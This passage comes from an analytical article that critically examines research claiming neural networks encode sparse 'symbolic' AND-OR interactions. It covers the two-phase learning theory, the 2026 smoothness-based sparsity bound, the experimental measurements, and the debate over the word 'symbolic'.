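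In the first phase of training, interactions of medium and high order shrank and those of low order grew. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of increasingly high order. Shortly after the second phase began, the gap between test loss and training loss widened quickly, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the start of overfitting. But test accuracy kept rising, so some of the more complex interactions may be useful rather than overfitted, contrary to the argument for the order cap.

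At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Ren and colleagues presented a mathematical account of the two phases. It does not follow the actual updates to a network's parameters. Instead, it takes the interactions of the fully trained network as a target and asks which interactions a noisy learner would have at an earlier point. The learner has one weight w(T) for every set T, which it adds to its output when all variables in T are visible. Noise with variance 2^|T| · σ² disturbs this on/off signal, in line with the growth of errors described above. If y(S) is the trained network's output with the variables in S visible, the learner's best weights minimise

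the average over all S of (y(S) − Σ w(T))² + σ² · Σ 2^|T| · w(T)²,

where the first sum covers the subsets of S and the second covers all sets. The second part is a penalty that doubles with every additional variable. When σ² is large, it keeps high-order weights small. As σ² falls, the learner can afford them.

For this model, Ren and colleagues prove an exact formula for the best weights at any noise level. They also prove that these weights equal the trained network's interactions when the noise is zero. Their central proposition is that low orders' advantage over high orders shrinks steadily as the noise falls. They support it with numerical checks for several values of n.

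The proof's link to real training is an assumption. Ren and colleagues argue that a network's parameters start as pure noise and become less noisy, but they do not derive the noise level, σ², from the training process. Instead, they chose the σ² that best matched the measured interactions at each stage of training. The close match in their plots shows that adjusting this one number can reproduce the distribution of interactions over orders, but it does not show that the theory can predict when each order will appear. They explain the first phase informally, as the network moving from its random starting point towards the solution for high noise.

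This account cannot support the order cap, because it takes the trained network's interactions as an input. If those include high-order interactions, the theory predicts only that the network will learn them late. Ren and colleagues expect a fully converged network to contain some high-order, overfitted interactions.

That expectation complicates the 2024 paper's reliance on the phrase "well-trained". The paper attributes dips in the average output curve to insufficient training. But further training introduces high-order interactions, so a network might stay within a low cap on interaction order at the end of the first phase and exceed it by the end of training.

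## A second argument from monotonicity and smoothness

In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou published a second argument for sparsity. It drops the order cap and the exponent p, keeps monotonicity, and adds a limit on how sharply the average output curve may bend. It also counts AND and OR interactions together, so an OR of nine variables is one interaction instead of 511.

### What smoothness rules out

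Zhang, Ren and Lou scale the output so that it is 0 for the fully masked input and at most 1 for the full input. Their smoothness criterion is

|ū(m+2) − 2ū(m+1) + ū(m)| ≤ C/n, for every m from 0 to n − 2,

where C on its own is a constant. The quantity between the bars is the second difference, which is the change from one step of the curve to the next. With five variables and C = 1, neighbouring steps may differ by at most 0.2. Both curves below rise throughout, but only the first is smooth enough.

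| Variables kept, m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual curve | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Sudden curve | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

The steps of the gradual curve grow by 0.05 each time. A single-variable effect and an AND pair, each with an effect of 0.5, would produce this curve. The sudden curve has a second difference of 0.75 and needs a much larger total effect. Between m = 2 and m = 3, an AND or OR with an effect of 1 raises the average by at most 0.2, whatever its order. A jump of 0.8 therefore needs interactions with a total absolute effect of at least 4, even though the output never exceeds 1.

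The criterion also excludes some sparse functions, such as an AND of all five variables. This function is a single interaction, but its curve stays at 0 until the last step and then jumps to 1. No value of p could accommodate an AND of two words out of ten in 2024, but that function now passes easily, provided that monotonicity allows the curve to start level, because its second difference is only 0.022.

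A fixed C allows steeper rises as n grows. With 100 variables and C = 1, the steps can grow from 0.01 to 0.10 and shrink again, taking the output from 0 to 1 as m increases by only 19. If that rise is in the middle of the curve, the interactions that produce it need a total effect of about 10 or more.

Zhang, Ren and Lou expect well-trained networks to meet both criteria, because averaging over many masked inputs smooths out irregular outputs. They report that both criteria hold for most inputs in the models they tested.

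### From one curve to a bound

The researchers first choose the list of AND and OR interactions with the smallest total absolute effect among all lists that reproduce the network's output to within ε on every masked input. An interaction is salient if its absolute effect exceeds ε.

The theory, like that of 2024, works from the average output curve. Let A(k) be the sum of all AND interactions of order k, as before, and let B(k) be the corresponding sum for OR interactions. An OR contributes to a masked input unless all k of its variables are masked, so the average output of the fitted list is

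h(m) = Σ C(m,k)/C(n,k) · A(k) + Σ [1 − C(n−m,k)/C(n,k)] · B(k), for k from 1 to n.

For a given curve, a computer can find the totals A(k) and B(k) that keep h(m) within ε of ū(m) at every m and have the smallest sum of absolute values. Call this smallest sum L (the paper uses M). The bound on the number of salient interactions is then

L / (η · ε).

Here the cancellation ratio η is the sum of the absolute values of each order's total, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. The reasoning follows Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper, but treats all orders together.

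Whether the bound holds depends on which interactions η describes. L is the smallest sum of order totals that any list could have with this curve. If a network's actual interactions have larger order totals, L/η understates their total effect. Consider this function of seven variables:

f = x₁x₂ + (x₃ OR x₄) − x₅ − x₆ + x₇.

These five interactions have a total absolute effect of 5. Their order totals are −1 for single variables, 1 for AND pairs and 1 for OR pairs, so η = 3/5. The average output curve is a straight line from 0 to 1, which one variable with an effect of 1 could also produce, so L is about 1. L/η is therefore about 1.7, a third of the true total.

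The bound is sound if η describes a list whose order totals add up to L. We can always construct such a list by spreading the totals that achieve L evenly over the sets of each order, then adding AND interactions for the difference between each output and the average output for the same number of kept variables. These additions cancel out within every order. The fitted list has the smallest total effect of any list, so its total is at most that of the constructed list. But the effects in the constructed list may cancel far more than those in the fitted one, so η measured on the fitted interactions cannot be used as the constructed list's η.

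### Ten thousand sampled curves

Zhang, Ren and Lou estimate L by sampling curves that meet the two criteria, rather than deriving a general limit on L from them. For each combination of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 of these curves uniformly and computed L for each. The 95th percentile of L was at most 7.8 in one group of settings and 108.5 in another. They compare these values with the 2^(n+1) possible AND and OR interactions and conclude that few interactions are salient.

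However, L is an amount of effect, not a number of interactions. If ε is 0.02 and η is 0.376, the average the researchers measured for language models, then an L of 7.8 limits the number of salient interactions to about 1,040, and an L of 108.5 limits it to about 14,400. Ten variables allow only about 2,000 interactions, so under the first limit at most about half can be salient, while the second limit excludes none. The same limits would be informative with many more variables, but the sampling does not establish how L grows with n.

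A percentile also leaves out the worst cases. A theorem about every network would need an upper bound on L that holds for every permitted curve, but 5% of the sampled curves lie above the 95th percentile, possibly far above it. L is a convex function of the curve, so it is largest at the corners of the set of permitted curves, where as many of the constraints as possible hold with equality. Uniform sampling rarely lands near a corner, so it is likely to miss the worst curves. There is also no reason to expect trained networks to produce curves with the same frequencies as a uniform sample.

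The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the result as a proof that the two criteria lead to sparse interactions. The earlier example with eight single-variable effects and 56 balanced triples is a counterexample. Its average output curve is a straight line, so it meets both criteria perfectly, yet 64 of its 255 possible AND interactions are salient. Only its η of 8/64, or 0.125, distinguishes it from a sparse function, and the difference is small.

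### The measurements

The experiments cover more models than the 2024 experiments did. Zhang, Ren and Lou tested four image networks (VGG-16 and three ResNets) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. They also tested language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families on 100 sentences, and PointNet on 100 point clouds of motorbikes. The language models have at most about 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 have.

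The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models, or 0.5% to 4% of those possible for ten variables. The 100 strongest interactions alone reproduced nearly all the variation in output across masked inputs (R² = 0.997). This is the paper's strongest evidence for sparsity, and it does not depend on the two criteria.

The fit has about twice as many possible interactions as outputs to match, so even for random outputs there is a best fit in which about half of the interactions are zero. The observed counts of nonzero interactions are far lower, which must be due to the networks' outputs and the tolerance. The tolerance ε is 2% of the difference between a model's outputs on the unmasked and fully masked input, averaged over all inputs. For an input whose difference is a tenth of the average, ε is 20% of that difference, so the fit can leave much more of the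 network's behaviour unexplained.

The cancellation ratio η was above 0.1 for 96.6% of the language-model samples, with a mean of 0.376. For the image networks, it was above 0.1 for 86.9% of samples, with a mean of 0.247. Zhang, Ren and Lou conclude that cancellation is limited. But an η of 0.1 multiplies the bound by ten, and about one image in eight had an η of 0.1 or lower. As in 2024, researchers have to compute the interactions before they can evaluate the bound.

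For image networks, the researchers counted interactions and checked the criteria on different input variables. They divided an early layer's feature map, the grid of values that the network computes from the image, into 25 blocks. For the counts, they masked the ten most active blocks and left the other 15 visible. For the criteria, they merged all 25 blocks into 13 variables. An image that meets the criteria with these 13 variables might not meet them with the ten used for counting.

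### Do the same interactions recur?

A short list of interactions could still be an arbitrary summary of the outputs. Li and Zhang therefore call interactions concepts only if they also recur across inputs and across networks trained for the same task, and consistently push the output towards or away from a category. In their motorbike network, for example, the combination of light, front wheel and mid frame had a positive effect in all five examples shown.

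Zhang, Ren and Lou tested whether salient interactions recur across inputs, using 50 photographs of faces with eyeglasses from the CelebA dataset and 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet. They collected the 100 most frequent salient interactions in each group. On average, these covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a face and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

Both figures are well above the roughly 10% that 100 randomly chosen interactions would cover. Part of the overlap may come from simplicity alone. Each input had nine variables, which allow only 81 interactions of orders 1 and 2. If networks mostly use single parts and pairs, a list of 100 can cover most of them without any preference for particular combinations. People had also matched the parts across inputs in advance, by labelling the nose in every face and the seat on every motorbike.

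To compare networks, the researchers paired Qwen2.5-7B with a distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with one based on Qwen. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. Sharing was highest at orders 1 and 2. The test used only next words to which both models gave the highest probability, which favours agreement.

The way the researchers extracted the interactions also makes agreement more likely. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had found that the usual search for the sparsest list of interactions is unstable. When they ran it twice on the same BERT language model and the same sentence, from different starting points, only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped.

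For example, if two words each have an effect of 1, the output is x₁ + x₂. An AND interaction and an OR interaction between the words, each with an effect of 1, give the same outputs and the same total effect. The first list treats the words as independent and the second has them acting together, but the two lists are equally sparse.

Chen and colleagues addressed this by fitting several networks at once and penalizing only the strongest version of each interaction. Once an interaction appears in one network, using it in another at the same strength or less adds no penalty. This makes the lists of interactions more stable, and the 2026 paper uses the method to find shared interactions. But the method favors shared interactions, which partly explains the overlap it finds. Applying it to a trained network and an untrained one would show how much of the overlap comes from the method.

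In a separate test, Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two VGG-16 networks on different halves of an image dataset. More than 70% of the first-order effect in one network also appeared in the other, but only 32.75% of the sixth-order effect did. Over all orders, 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect recurred, so by this measure, most of what the first network had learned was specific to it. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* reports a sharper divide in twelve networks, with almost nothing above order 3 recurring. That comparison mostly paired networks of different designs, which may explain the difference.

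### Whether "symbolic" is the right word

In 2024, Ren and colleagues used "symbolic concepts" as another name for "sparse primitive inference patterns". An interaction is symbolic in the limited sense that its trigger is discrete, since a set of variables is either fully present or not. The trigger also depends on the baseline values and input variables that the researchers choose, including the phrases in each sentence.

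Other researchers expect more from a symbol. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) describes a three-stage mechanism in language models. Early layers convert words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to each other, middle layers predict the next variable from the pattern so far, and later layers look up the word that variable stands for. Because a variable can stand for any word, a rule like "the third item repeats the first" applies to new combinations of words, whereas an interaction between "raining", "cats" and "dogs" applies only to those words.

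The evidence also differs. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports symbolic structures in a network's internal vectors and tests whether the network uses them by making precise changes to those vectors to alter its behaviour. Zhang's group instead masks parts of the input, or of an early layer, and describes the resulting outputs. Two networks with identical outputs on all masked inputs have identical interactions, even if they compute those outputs in completely different ways.

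In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic methods in explainable AI, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano write that such methods promise explanations that are, among other things, faithful and compositional. Interactions are faithful to the outputs on masked versions of one input, and they are compositional only in that their effects add up. So "sparse interactions" describes what Zhang's group has measured more accurately than "symbolic patterns" does.

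Zhang, Ren and Lou ask whether symbolic patterns reflect "a natural law rather than chance", and suggest that such patterns may emerge in other black-box systems, since their argument does not depend on a network's architecture. This makes the argument general, but it also means that nothing in it is specific to how neural networks learn or compute. In their discussion, they concede that AND-OR interactions "are not the only possible representation" and are not fully equivalent to the function that a network computes. The Fourier terms discussed earlier are one alternative.

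They also hope for "communicative learning", in which people would inspect a network's inference as symbolic patterns and adjust those patterns, as a complement to ordinary training. The pruning paper contains a small step in this direction. The researchers trained two networks together and penalised interactions that only one of them had. Image networks trained this way could have more parameters removed without losing accuracy than networks trained without the penalty. The penalty acts on all unshared interactions at once. Adjusting a single interaction would be harder, because no particular parameter stores it.
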